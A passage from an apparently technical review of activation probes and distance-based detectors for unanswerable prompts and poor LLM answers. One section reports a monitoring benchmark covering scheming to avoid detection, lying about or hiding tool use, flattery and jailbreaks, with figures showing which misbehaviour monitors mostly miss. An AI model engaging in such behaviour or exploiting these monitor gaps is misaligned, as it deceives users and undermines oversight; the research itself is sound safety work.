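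Probes for correctness also have trouble transferring. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a difference-in-means direction to about 48,500 trivia questions and tested whether it predicted correct answers on other datasets. The table shows AUROCs for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All of the questions are answerable.

| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trivia, held out from training | 0.73–0.83 |
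| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K, school maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction trained on trivia also worked on other facts and simple sums, but failed on word problems that take several steps. Its success on sums suggests that arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure. A direction trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on GSM8K, so the activations contain a correctness signal for word problems, but not along the trivia direction. Directions trained on the smaller datasets were also mostly orthogonal to each other, except those for cities and birth years.

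Correctness probes can transfer well within mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small neural network on a model's activations to predict whether the model would solve a problem. A network trained on GSM8K did almost as well on the competition problems in OlympiadBench as one trained on them, and a network trained on OlympiadBench beat the other methods on GSM8K. These networks are nonlinear and predict correctness rather than unanswerability, but the pattern resembles that of answerability probes, which also transfer best between datasets that pose the same kind of problem.

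### Three kinds of unanswerability in one experiment

The studies so far differ in models, layers and measures, which makes it hard to compare transfer within a kind with transfer between kinds. Kamiński and colleagues put three kinds into one experiment, with two datasets for each:

- maths problems that leave out a needed quantity (SUM and UMWP)
- questions whose passage lacks the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue)
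- questions that nobody can answer (SelfAware and KUQ, which covers the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals)

Each logistic regression probe was trained on about 600 questions from one dataset and applied to the others without adjustment. Between the two maths datasets, AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 over all six models and both directions. Between the passage datasets, they ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. Both the maths and the passage probes far outperformed word counts on their own datasets.

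Transfer between maths and passage questions depended heavily on the layer. At the layer with the best average across four of the datasets, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding KUQ and MuSiQue to the selection changed the best layer in three models, for example from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. With the new layers, AUROCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 between maths and SQuAD 2.0, and from 0.17 to 0.90 between maths and MuSiQue. An AUROC far below chance implies that the two kinds of unanswerable question differ from answerable ones in partly opposite directions, even though the probe worked well on the dataset it was trained on.

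Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer transferred worst. SelfAware probes had an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware and 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. This is weaker evidence for a separate signal than it appears, because the wording of the questions complicates the comparison. A word-count classifier reached 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. KUQ also takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so good transfer between the two datasets is poor evidence of a common answerability signal.

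Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the effect of wording. They predicted each activation from the words of the question, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on what was left. The new SelfAware probes still reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, and their AUROCs on SUM rose in all six models. The SUM AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in Gemma 4 12B, but only from 0.46 to 0.53 in Granite 4.1 8B. In some models, the original probe probably relied so much on vocabulary that it missed a signal SelfAware shares with SUM's maths problems.

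The angles between directions were equally inconclusive. In all six models, the difference-in-means direction for questions that nobody can answer was farther from the maths and passage directions than those were from each other, when measured in the original coordinates. Rescaling the activations to give every direction the same variance removed this extra separation, and in three models significantly reversed it. Kamiński and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models represent these questions separately.

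A probe can also fail when the format changes but the kind of unanswerability stays the same. In another experiment, the user revealed the details of a task one message at a time, so the task became answerable partway through the conversation. Probes trained on single questions should have detected the change, because the problem was again missing information. In three of the four models tested, their AUROCs at the middle and late layers were between 0.20 and 0.55. The probes classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74–98% of conversations.

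Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, so the activations did contain the information. But a word-count classifier trained on the user's messages reached 0.91, and the number of messages so far was also informative. These probes may have learned how such conversations usually unfold without learning to recognise when a task is complete.

### One shared signal or several?

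These results could mean that language models have a single, moderately strong answerability signal, and that a probe is much more accurate on its own dataset because it also uses cues specific to that dataset. They could also mean that models have several signals, such as one for missing information, one for unknown names and one for speculative questions, and that transfer depends on which signals two datasets share.

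The 4,096-dimensional example shows that these readings shade into each other. Suppose again that activations have the same Gaussian spread in every direction, and that a new kind of unanswerable prompt lies δ standard deviations from the answerable mean. If θ is the angle between its displacement and the direction of a well-trained probe, the probe's AUROC on the new kind is

AUROC = Φ(δ cos θ / √2)

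With δ = 4, the AUROC is 0.998 for a perfectly aligned probe (cos θ = 1), 0.92 for cos θ = 0.5, 0.76 for cos θ = 0.25, and 0.5 for a probe at a right angle (cos θ = 0). A probe can therefore do clearly better than chance on a kind of question whose direction only partly overlaps with its own, even if the overlap is small. An AUROC of 0.76 doesn't by itself show that two kinds of question have the same signal.

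The formula also gives a rough estimate of the overlap in Wagner's experiments with Gemma 2 2B. The SelfAware probe's AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a displacement of 2.9 standard deviations. The probe trained on invented countries scored 0.64 on SelfAware, which corresponds to 0.5 standard deviations along its direction. The cosine between the two directions would then be about 0.17, making them nearly perpendicular. On CREPE, the best direction scored 0.74 (0.9 standard deviations) and the SelfAware probe scored 0.65 (0.55 standard deviations), which gives a cosine of about 0.6.

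On these figures, speculative questions have much more in common with false premises than with invented countries. The estimates assume that each dataset's activations vary in the same way and that training found the best direction for each probe, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. It is also unclear what the shared component represents. It might be a signal for questions without a straightforward answer, or just a more conversational style among the questions labelled unanswerable in SelfAware and CREPE.

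The evidence fits several overlapping signals better than a single one. Probes for missing information transfer well between datasets of the same kind, and vocabulary doesn't explain this. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* also found that one linear direction separated answerable from impossible questions in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, but its impossible questions all break formal rules, for example by asking for the cotangent of −540°. With a single signal, it is harder to explain why the same probe can do well on equations and badly on celebrities, and why transfer between maths and passages can reverse at a different layer.

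The evidence for a shared component is still reasonably strong. SelfAware probes scored above chance on CREPE in all five models Wagner tested, and removing the effect of vocabulary improved transfer from SelfAware to SUM in all six models Kamiński tested. Poor transfer by an ordinary probe doesn't rule out a shared component, because the probe may give most of its weight to an easier cue.

A more decisive test would use questions that nobody can answer, matched in wording with answerable ones. Kamiński and colleagues say such a test is still missing. An easier test would be to train a probe on CREPE, where wording reveals less about whether a question is answerable, and apply it to SelfAware. If the cosine for Gemma 2 2B is about 0.6, that probe should reach an AUROC of about 0.89. A score close to 0.5 would suggest that the SelfAware probe's accuracy comes mainly from the style and source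 of the questions.

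## Do distance scores cope better with new kinds of prompts?

Probes trained on SelfAware's speculative questions were close to chance on maths problems that left out a needed quantity. A distance score can't fail in quite this way. Its reference set ideally contains only answerable prompts, so it can't come to depend on the wording or format of one kind of unanswerable prompt. If a new kind produces unusual activations, the score should flag it.

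This argument assumes that new kinds of unanswerable prompt produce unusual activations and that new answerable prompts mostly don't. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a large perpendicular shift made the distance score flag 99% of prompts, whether the cause was a new kind of unanswerability or a new topic. The experiments below test distance scores on real activations under various changes. The targets are faulty reasoning rules, unsafe content, misaligned conversations and hallucinated answers rather than unanswerable prompts, so the results are evidence about how distance scores handle novelty in general.

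### Detecting a faulty rule

In their experiment with faulty rules, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 16 "Alice-like" names to signal correct answers and 16 "Bob-like" names to signal the faulty rule. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test set used twelve other names of each type and the hardest quarter. A detector therefore had to flag the faulty rule without flagging harmless changes in names, questions and difficulty. The publisher's detector would face a similar problem, because new kinds of unanswerable question will arrive along with new topics.

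Averaged over the tasks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, and the local outlier factor had 0.846 and 0.762. Both scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over layers, with Mahalanobis distance first in each cell and the local outlier factor second.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
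| Subtraction | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Population of a city | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.49 |
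| Science questions | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.57 |

Both scores worked well on arithmetic. On the other tasks, they were inconsistent for Mistral and close to chance for Llama. Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, so there was little to detect on those tasks. But it had learned the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the distance scores didn't detect those either.

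Johnston and Belrose work at the research group EleutherAI, which also published shorter reports on this project. In one of these, *MAD research update 2*, the team concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. They then gave the work a lower priority.

The distance between the two groups' activations explained much of the variation. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the group means by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The 4,096-dimensional example gives similar figures. The distance score's AUROC was 0.55 at a displacement of 4 standard deviations (a ratio of about 0.004) and 0.999 at a displacement of 20 (a ratio of about 0.1). The match is only rough because the example assumes equal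 variance in every direction, which real activations don't have.

### What happened when the researchers added names

The original version of the experiment was easier. Prompts for correct answers began with "Alice:" and prompts for the faulty rule began with "Bob:", according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. The reference set contained only Alice prompts, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt with a different name. This shortcut fails in the version with 32 names, because the names in both groups of test prompts are missing from the reference set.

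Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. On every task except modular addition, adding names did not improve detection, and in many cases it made detection much worse. This supports their suspicion that the detector had been responding to the names and not only to the faulty rule.

A test of unanswerable prompts could go wrong in the same way. If the publisher tested a distance score on questions about invented animals and real ones, a high AUROC might only mean that the score reacts to unfamiliar names. Putting unfamiliar names in both groups would show whether it does.

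### Would a different score have worked better?

Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor make different assumptions about the shape of the reference set, but they succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, where their results had a correlation of 0.97. A third score counted the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on a test prompt but never on the reference set, and its results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance. Changing the distance formula is therefore unlikely to fix a detector if the activations don't separate the groups.

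Johnston and colleagues also tried replacing activations with estimates of how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affected the model's answer. This sometimes helped. When they combined the scores from all layers, the local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 0.96 with these estimates on the sentence-pair task in Mistral, compared with 0.51 with activations. Across all tasks, however, the estimates were about as good as activations for Mistral and slightly worse for Llama.

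Using unlabelled test prompts helped more consistently. One score gave extra weight to the direction in which the test prompts varied most compared with the reference set. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The publisher receives unlabelled questions every day, so it could try something similar, although a popular new topic would also add variation.

For comparison, Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect the faulty rules in Mistral. Its average AUROC was 0.642, well below that of both distance scores. It did well on populations (0.91) and hemispheres (0.84), but scored only 0.41 to 0.50 on the four arithmetic tasks. The local outlier factor scored at least as high as the probe on eight of the nine tasks. This supports the argument that distance scores avoid a probe's dependence on its training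 examples, although a probe trained on some of the faulty rules would have been a stronger baseline.

### Detecting unsafe responses

Distance scores also did fairly well in a much larger comparison, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built reference sets of about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. The cases to detect were harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to get past a model's safety training. For every example, they recorded the activation at the last token of the model's response.

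They compared Mahalanobis distance with other "one-class" methods, which also learn only from safe examples. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the safe activations, while a Gaussian mixture describes them as several elliptical clouds instead of one. The table gives ranges over the six models. The last column shows how many unsafe cases each method caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones.

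| Method | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76–0.91 | 26–64% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.76–0.89 | 19–69% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.78–0.94 | 34–73% |
| Linear probe trained with unsafe labels | 0.97–0.99 | 88–96% |

Two other methods, which first trained a neural network to learn a new representation of the safe data, did worse, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.71. Mahalanobis distance did much better here than in Agnimo and colleagues' tests on response quality, where it was often below chance. This may be because the reference set here was about 200 times larger and contained only safe examples, or because unsafe responses differ from safe ones more obviously than wrong answers do from right ones.

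The test was also fairly favorable to distance scores. The reference set contained safe examples from the same benchmarks as the unsafe ones, including correct refusals of the attacks, so an unfamiliar benchmark format couldn't cause many false alarms. Chen and colleagues treat the probe as an upper limit because it had access to unsafe labels. The table shows how much worse a detector does without labels when they are available, but not how the probe would do on a kind of harm missing from its training data.

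### Misalignment that nobody trained for

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested detection of new kinds of failure with their benchmark, MOOD. Its training set has about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and its seven test sets contain kinds of misbehaviour deliberately left out of the training set. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the training set as a safety classifier, fitted a Mahalanobis distance to its last-token activations for safe conversations, and added a multiple of this distance to the classifier's score.

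The table shows the percentage of conversations that the version built on Gemma 2 9B flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The last row contains harmless conversations, so flagging them is an error.

| Conversations | Classifier alone | Classifier plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of the kind used in training | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 |
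| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Harmless, translated into Swahili | 0.0 | 98.4 |

Adding the distance score raised the average over the seven new kinds of prompts from about 31% to 38%. With the familiar kind included, the average over all eight sets rose from 38.8% to 44.8%. An ensemble of five classifiers reached 37.1% on the same eight sets, so combining several scores doesn't by itself explain the gain. Adding the distance raised the eight-set average in all six models that Feng and colleagues tried, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points.

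Most of the gain, however, depended on using activations from a model already trained with labels. When Feng and colleagues computed the distance from the original Gemma model's last-token activations, the eight-set average was 39.4%, barely above the classifier alone. They didn't report results for the distance by itself. The publisher's distance score would use activations from a model not trained to detect unanswerable questions, so the smaller gain may be the better guide to how it would perform.

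Plots of the activations in another model, Qwen2.5 32B, help explain why some kinds benefited more than others. Ordinary conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts at control lay near this line, so the distance added little. Insecure code and deception about tools lay farther from it and had the largest relative gains, although the detector still missed most of them.

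### Comparing a response with its own prompt

A distance score can avoid the problem of unfamiliar topics by comparing each response with the prompt that produced it instead of with a fixed reference set. If a prompt is about a new topic, its passage and a faithful answer will both be about that topic, so the answer shouldn't look unusual just because the topic is new. However, the system has to generate a response first, and the score detects unfaithful answers rather than unanswerable prompts.

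Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, used this approach to detect hallucinated answers to prompts that supply a passage. They treat the prompt's token activations as one sample and the response's as another, and measure the difference between them with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

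Here x and x′ are activations of prompt tokens, y and y′ are activations of response tokens, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two activations move apart. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among prompt tokens and 0.7 among response tokens. The result is 0 if the average similarity between the two groups is 0.65, and 0.3 if it is 0.5. The higher result suggests that the response has departed from the prompt.

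This number also depends on how long the two texts are, so Oblovatny and colleagues compare it with 2,048 values simulated under the assumption that there is no difference, and score the response by how extreme its value is. They average the scores from up to six attention heads. The method needs no reference set, but it does need labelled examples to choose the heads.

They also tried choosing the heads with SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence contradicts or follows from the other. The table gives AUROCs for detecting hallucinated responses, with ranges across Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

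| Responses | Heads chosen with hallucination labels | With SNLI | With MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about SQuAD passages | 0.78–0.94 | 0.54–0.94 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Answers to web search questions | 0.64–0.69 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.63–0.68 |
| News summaries | 0.53–0.60 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.53–0.60 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 0.55–0.60 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.51–0.55 |

On SQuAD, the method's results were excellent with suitable heads but below chance with heads chosen on MNLI, so it is still sensitive to its fitting data even without a reference set. On the summaries, it was only slightly better than chance however the heads were chosen.

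Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, replace the average similarities with a count of nearest neighbours. They pool the activations of prompt and response tokens, find each prompt token's k closest neighbours in the pool, and count how many are also prompt tokens. If the two groups have the same distribution, the expected count is

k · n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1)

where n₁ is the number of prompt tokens and n is the total. With 80 prompt tokens, 20 response tokens and k = 1, this is about 64. If the response tokens lay far from all the prompt tokens, the count would be 80. The formula treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations. Even a faithful response might therefore form its own cluster and raise the count.

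Neither method distinguishes an abstention from an unfaithful answer. A reply such as "The passage doesn't give the treaty's name" adds no false information, but the activations of such a short reply might be quite unlike those of a passage on whaling. Mahalanobis distance penalised correct abstentions in some of Agnimo and colleagues' tests, so the publisher would need to check that its score didn't do the same.

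### False alarms on new topics

MOOD provides the clearest measurement of false alarms caused by novelty. The detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili but, at the same threshold, only 1.8% of conversations with insecure code. The distance responded far more strongly to the unfamiliar language than to the misbehaviour it was meant to help find.

Feng and colleagues largely fixed this by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set. The false-alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate over the eight unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. The publisher could add a few answerable questions whenever it covered a new topic. But someone would have to notice the topic and check the questions, and until then the system would refuse most readers who asked about it.

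Chen and colleagues also found high false-alarm rates for new kinds of English text, a less extreme change than a new language. They tested two harmless datasets missing from the reference set. One was HellaSwag, a set of questions about the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and the other was a collection of ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, their detector flagged between 12% and 92% of these new ones, depending on the model. In three of the six models, unsafe examples now tended to score lower than safe ones, with AUROCs of 0.27 to 0.45.

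These figures are for Chen and colleagues' own score, the distance to the nearest cluster centre in selected sparse-autoencoder features. Chen and colleagues don't give the corresponding figures for Mahalanobis distance, but their score had done about as well as Mahalanobis distance on familiar data. A detector can therefore do well on familiar data and still have this problem.

Suppose the publisher adds a new topic and receives 1,000 questions about it, 80 of them unanswerable. Chen and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 62% for Gemma 4 26B. At that rate, the system would refuse about 570 of the 920 answerable questions. Even if it caught all 80 unanswerable ones, only about 12% of its refusals would be correct. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let through more unanswerable questions on familiar topics, where the score is already weak.

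### Misses on prompts that look ordinary

Distance scores make the opposite error when a prompt should trigger abstention but its activations look ordinary. At the 5% threshold, Mahalanobis distance missed 36% to 74% of unsafe cases in Chen and colleagues' experiment, while the probe missed 4% to 12%. In MOOD, even the combination of classifier and distance missed over 90% of the conversations involving deception about tools or insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter for its training, and a distance score can't recover them.

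None of these rates applies directly to unanswerable prompts, but the risk is probably greatest for questions that resemble answerable ones, such as those about the 1937 treaty and storing current in power plants. If such questions shift the activations only slightly, a distance score will miss most of them, as it did in the 4,096-dimensional example. It may work better on questions about invented animals, if readers rarely ask answerable questions with equally strange names.

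## Does combining distances with labels make a detector more robust?

Probes can depend too heavily on the kind of example they were trained on, while distance scores flag unfamiliar but harmless inputs and miss small shifts. Several detectors combine the two, for example by taking distances as inputs and using labels to set the weight of each one. Researchers trained and tested these detectors on the quality or truth of responses, not on unanswerable prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about answerability.

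### A regression on distances

Vazhentsev and colleagues built a supervised detector from the token-level distances that had done best in their unsupervised tests. It needs training questions, the model's responses to them and a grade for each response. They fit it in six steps:

1. Split the graded responses into two parts.
2. In the first part, keep only the good responses, and compute the mean and covariance of their token activations at every layer.
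3. For each response in the second part, compute every token's Mahalanobis distance at every layer, then average over the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this reduces each response to 32 numbers.
4. Replace the 32 numbers with their first ten principal components, because distances at different layers tend to rise and fall together.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the grade from the ten components, with the sign reversed so that a high score means a poor response.
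6. Recompute the means and covariances from both parts.

The method is called SATMD, or SATRMD when it uses relative Mahalanobis distance. Without the split, the regression would be trained on smaller distances than it is given in use.

Labels solve one problem with plain distances. If poor responses lie closer to the mean than good ones at some layer, the regression can learn to treat small distances there as a sign of a poor response. But a distance doesn't record direction, and the regression can't recover that information. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a shift of 4 standard deviations gave the distance score an AUROC of 0.55, and no weight on that one distance could raise it.

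When the training and test responses came from the same dataset, SATRMD had a higher PRR than the neural probe SAPLMA in 13 of 16 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B. On SciQ, a set of science questions with short answers, SATRMD had a PRR of 0.54 and SAPLMA had 0.39. SAPLMA did better on trivia, with 0.52 against SATRMD's 0.39.

### Adding the probability of the answer

The probability a model assigns to its own response needs no training and is hard to beat on short answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore added it to the detector, either as an eleventh input to the regression or through a hybrid rule called HUQ.

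The hybrid uses the regression's score to decide when answer probability is enough. If the score is below a cutoff, the response counts as familiar, and the hybrid ranks it by its improbability alone. Above the cutoff, it mixes two ranks:

score = (1 − α) × rank of the regression score + α × rank of the improbability

The score combines ranks because distances and probabilities have different scales, as Agnimo and colleagues point out about similar hybrids. Suppose α is 0.4, and a response has a higher regression score than 90% of the training responses and is less probable than 50% of them. With ranks written as fractions, its score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Graded responses from the second part of the data determine α and the cutoffs.

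In tests on familiar data, the regression with answer probability as an input had the best mean rank of 14 methods for Llama, at 2.94. The hybrid with SATRMD came next at 3.44, ahead of SAPLMA at 5.50 and answer probability alone at 7.81.

### Leaving out one dataset

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the detectors on each dataset after training them on 400 responses from each of the others. The table gives PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B. "Overlap" means the grade measures shared wording with a reference answer, and "agreement" means it comes from AlignScore, a model that estimates factual consistency with the reference.

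| Dataset left out | Answer probability | Hybrid | Regression plus probability | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, overlap | 0.452 | 0.413 | 0.207 | 0.241 |
| SamSum, agreement | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.314 | 0.075 |
| MedQUAD, overlap | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.304 | 0.079 |
| MedQUAD, agreement | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.304 | 0.129 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.122 | 0.009 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.091 |
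| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.770 | 0.681 | −0.097 |
| Mean rank among eight methods | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

The hybrid has the best mean rank, but ranks don't reflect the size of each difference. In the first five rows, its score is within 0.04 of answer probability's, and it loses in one more row than it wins. Similar results are expected, since the hybrid uses only answer probability for responses that look familiar.

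Almost all of the hybrid's advantage comes from SciQ and especially MMLU. The MMLU result is impressive because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions. However, answer probability alone reached 0.78 on MMLU with Gemma 2 9B, about the same as the hybrid's 0.77 with Llama. The hybrid's large gain may therefore depend on answer probability working unusually badly for Llama on MMLU.

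### Five degrees of shift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to find out how quickly such detectors fail. Their evaluation, ProbeDrift, keeps the number of training examples at 1,800 and changes where they come from. The table shows average PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, three datasets with answers of about two words. The hybrid again uses SATRMD.

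| Training data | SAPLMA, middle layer | SAPLMA, last layer | SATRMD | Hybrid | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| One other question-answering dataset (MedQUAD) | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
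| One summarisation dataset (SamSum) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Answer probability stays at 0.57 because it uses no training data. Across both models in the study, only one existing method beat it on short answers under any shift. This was the hybrid with ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which reached 0.59 for Llama when trained on nine other datasets.

The distance regression was much less robust than the middle-layer probe for Llama, but about as robust for Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma, its PRR under the four shifts ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, compared with 0.11 to 0.35 for the probe. Whether distances or activations are the better input may therefore depend on the model.

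MedQUAD is a question-answering dataset like the test sets, yet training on it gave the worst results for the middle-layer probe, so the settings don't form a smooth scale. MedQUAD's long answers may matter more here than the type of task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in topic, length, difficulty and diversity.

On three datasets with longer answers, averaging about 37 words, no trained detector had a PRR above 0.12 under any shift. Answer probability also did poorly, with a PRR of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma.

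Misplaced thresholds alone don't explain these failures, because PRR depends only on the order of the scores. When Stacey and colleagues trained linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes could still predict answer quality. The activations evidently contained information about answer quality, but the relation between the activations and quality had changed.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

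The leave-one-out test of Vazhentsev and colleagues corresponds to the mildest shift in ProbeDrift. Some of the nine varied training datasets are likely to resemble the one left out. The hybrid's PRR of 0.47 in that setting is respectable, and only the stronger shifts show how much the hybrid depends on its training data.

The studies also held out different datasets for testing, with only SciQ in common. ProbeDrift used MMLU, the source of the hybrid's largest gain, only for training. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on such probes and found the same problem, with no two papers testing the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

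SAPLMA's weak result in the earlier study is harder to explain. With SciQ left out, Vazhentsev and colleagues report a PRR of 0.09, while Stacey and colleagues report 0.57 with the middle layer and 0.24 with the last. Averaged over five training runs, Stacey and colleagues' figures are 0.51 and 0.08, so the earlier result looks like that of a last-layer probe. Stacey and colleagues list the earlier study among those that used the last layer, but Vazhentsev and colleagues write that they used the middle one.

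The layer can't be the whole explanation. When trained on SciQ itself, the last-layer probe of Stacey and colleagues reached 0.61, while SAPLMA reached only 0.39 in the earlier study despite having more training examples. Some other difference in how the two groups built or trained the probe must also have mattered. The comparison with SAPLMA is therefore weak evidence that distances make a detector more robust than a well-built probe.

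### Layers, tokens and exact solutions

Stacey and colleagues then varied one choice at a time, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA (a set of biomedical research questions). The PRRs below are averages over Llama and Gemma. All rows except the second use the middle layer, and the last two replace SAPLMA with a linear probe.

| Probe | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
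| SAPLMA, average over response tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| The same, but at the last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| SAPLMA, last response token | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| SAPLMA, last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Linear probe, trained by gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe, exact least-squares solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The choice of token or layer can matter much more when the task changes. On familiar data, the last response token works almost as well as the average, but its score falls to 0.09 on a different task. Moving to the last layer lowers the score by 0.06 on the same dataset and by 0.30 on different tasks. The middle layers were also the most robust in five of the six models that Stacey and colleagues compared. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, somewhat later layers did better.

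The two linear probes have the same form and inputs and differ only in how they are trained. With fewer examples than dimensions, the exact solution also fits the noise in the training grades. Gradient descent approaches such a solution gradually, and stopping early has a similar effect to penalising large weights. Adding an explicit penalty raised the exact solution's results to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.11, still well below those from gradient descent.

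The row for the last prompt token is the most relevant to the publisher, because only that probe works before the model has answered. It predicts response quality less accurately than the same probe averaged over the response tokens, but that may be because quality depends partly on words the model hasn't generated yet. The gap may not apply to answerability, which depends only on the prompt.

### What counts as a good answer?

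The grades used for training also affect robustness. Stacey and colleagues compared grades from AlignScore, which takes little compute, with grades from a language model for the middle-layer probe on Llama. On short answers, training on the language model's grades slightly improved transfer, even when AlignScore did the final grading. The PRR for probes trained on nine other datasets rose from 0.52 to 0.56.

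On PubMedQA, the two kinds of grade led to very different detectors. A probe trained on the language model's grades had a PRR of 0.69 when the same model graded the test responses, but −0.08 when AlignScore did. Some responses to PubMedQA are a bare yes or no and others include an explanation, and AlignScore gives the bare ones low grades. A probe trained on AlignScore could therefore do somewhat better by detecting missing explanations, although Stacey and colleagues found that separating the two groups wasn't enough to perform well.

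The probe also looked more robust when the language model graded the test responses. On short answers under the four shifts, a probe trained on AlignScore had a PRR of 0.31 to 0.55 with the language model's grades and 0.26 to 0.46 with AlignScore's. Both ranges are still well below the in-distribution results of 0.68 and 0.63, respectively.

### Using distance to decide when to trust a probe

A distance can also measure how far a probe's result deserves trust. Stacey and colleagues call their version Hybrid Back-Off. It computes the share R of training examples that lie closer to the training mean than the new response does, then sets the weight of answer probability to

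w = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and w = 1 otherwise

The middle-layer probe gets the remaining weight, 1 − w, and the rule combines the two scores as ranks. For a response farther out than exactly 20% of the training examples, the weights are 0.7 for answer probability and 0.3 for the probe. If a response is farther out than at least half of them, its score depends on answer probability alone. If test responses are distributed like the training examples, the probe's average weight is only one eighth.

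Even this small weight helps on familiar data. The table gives PRRs on short answers.

| Training data | Llama: back-off | Llama: answer probability | Gemma: back-off | Gemma: answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
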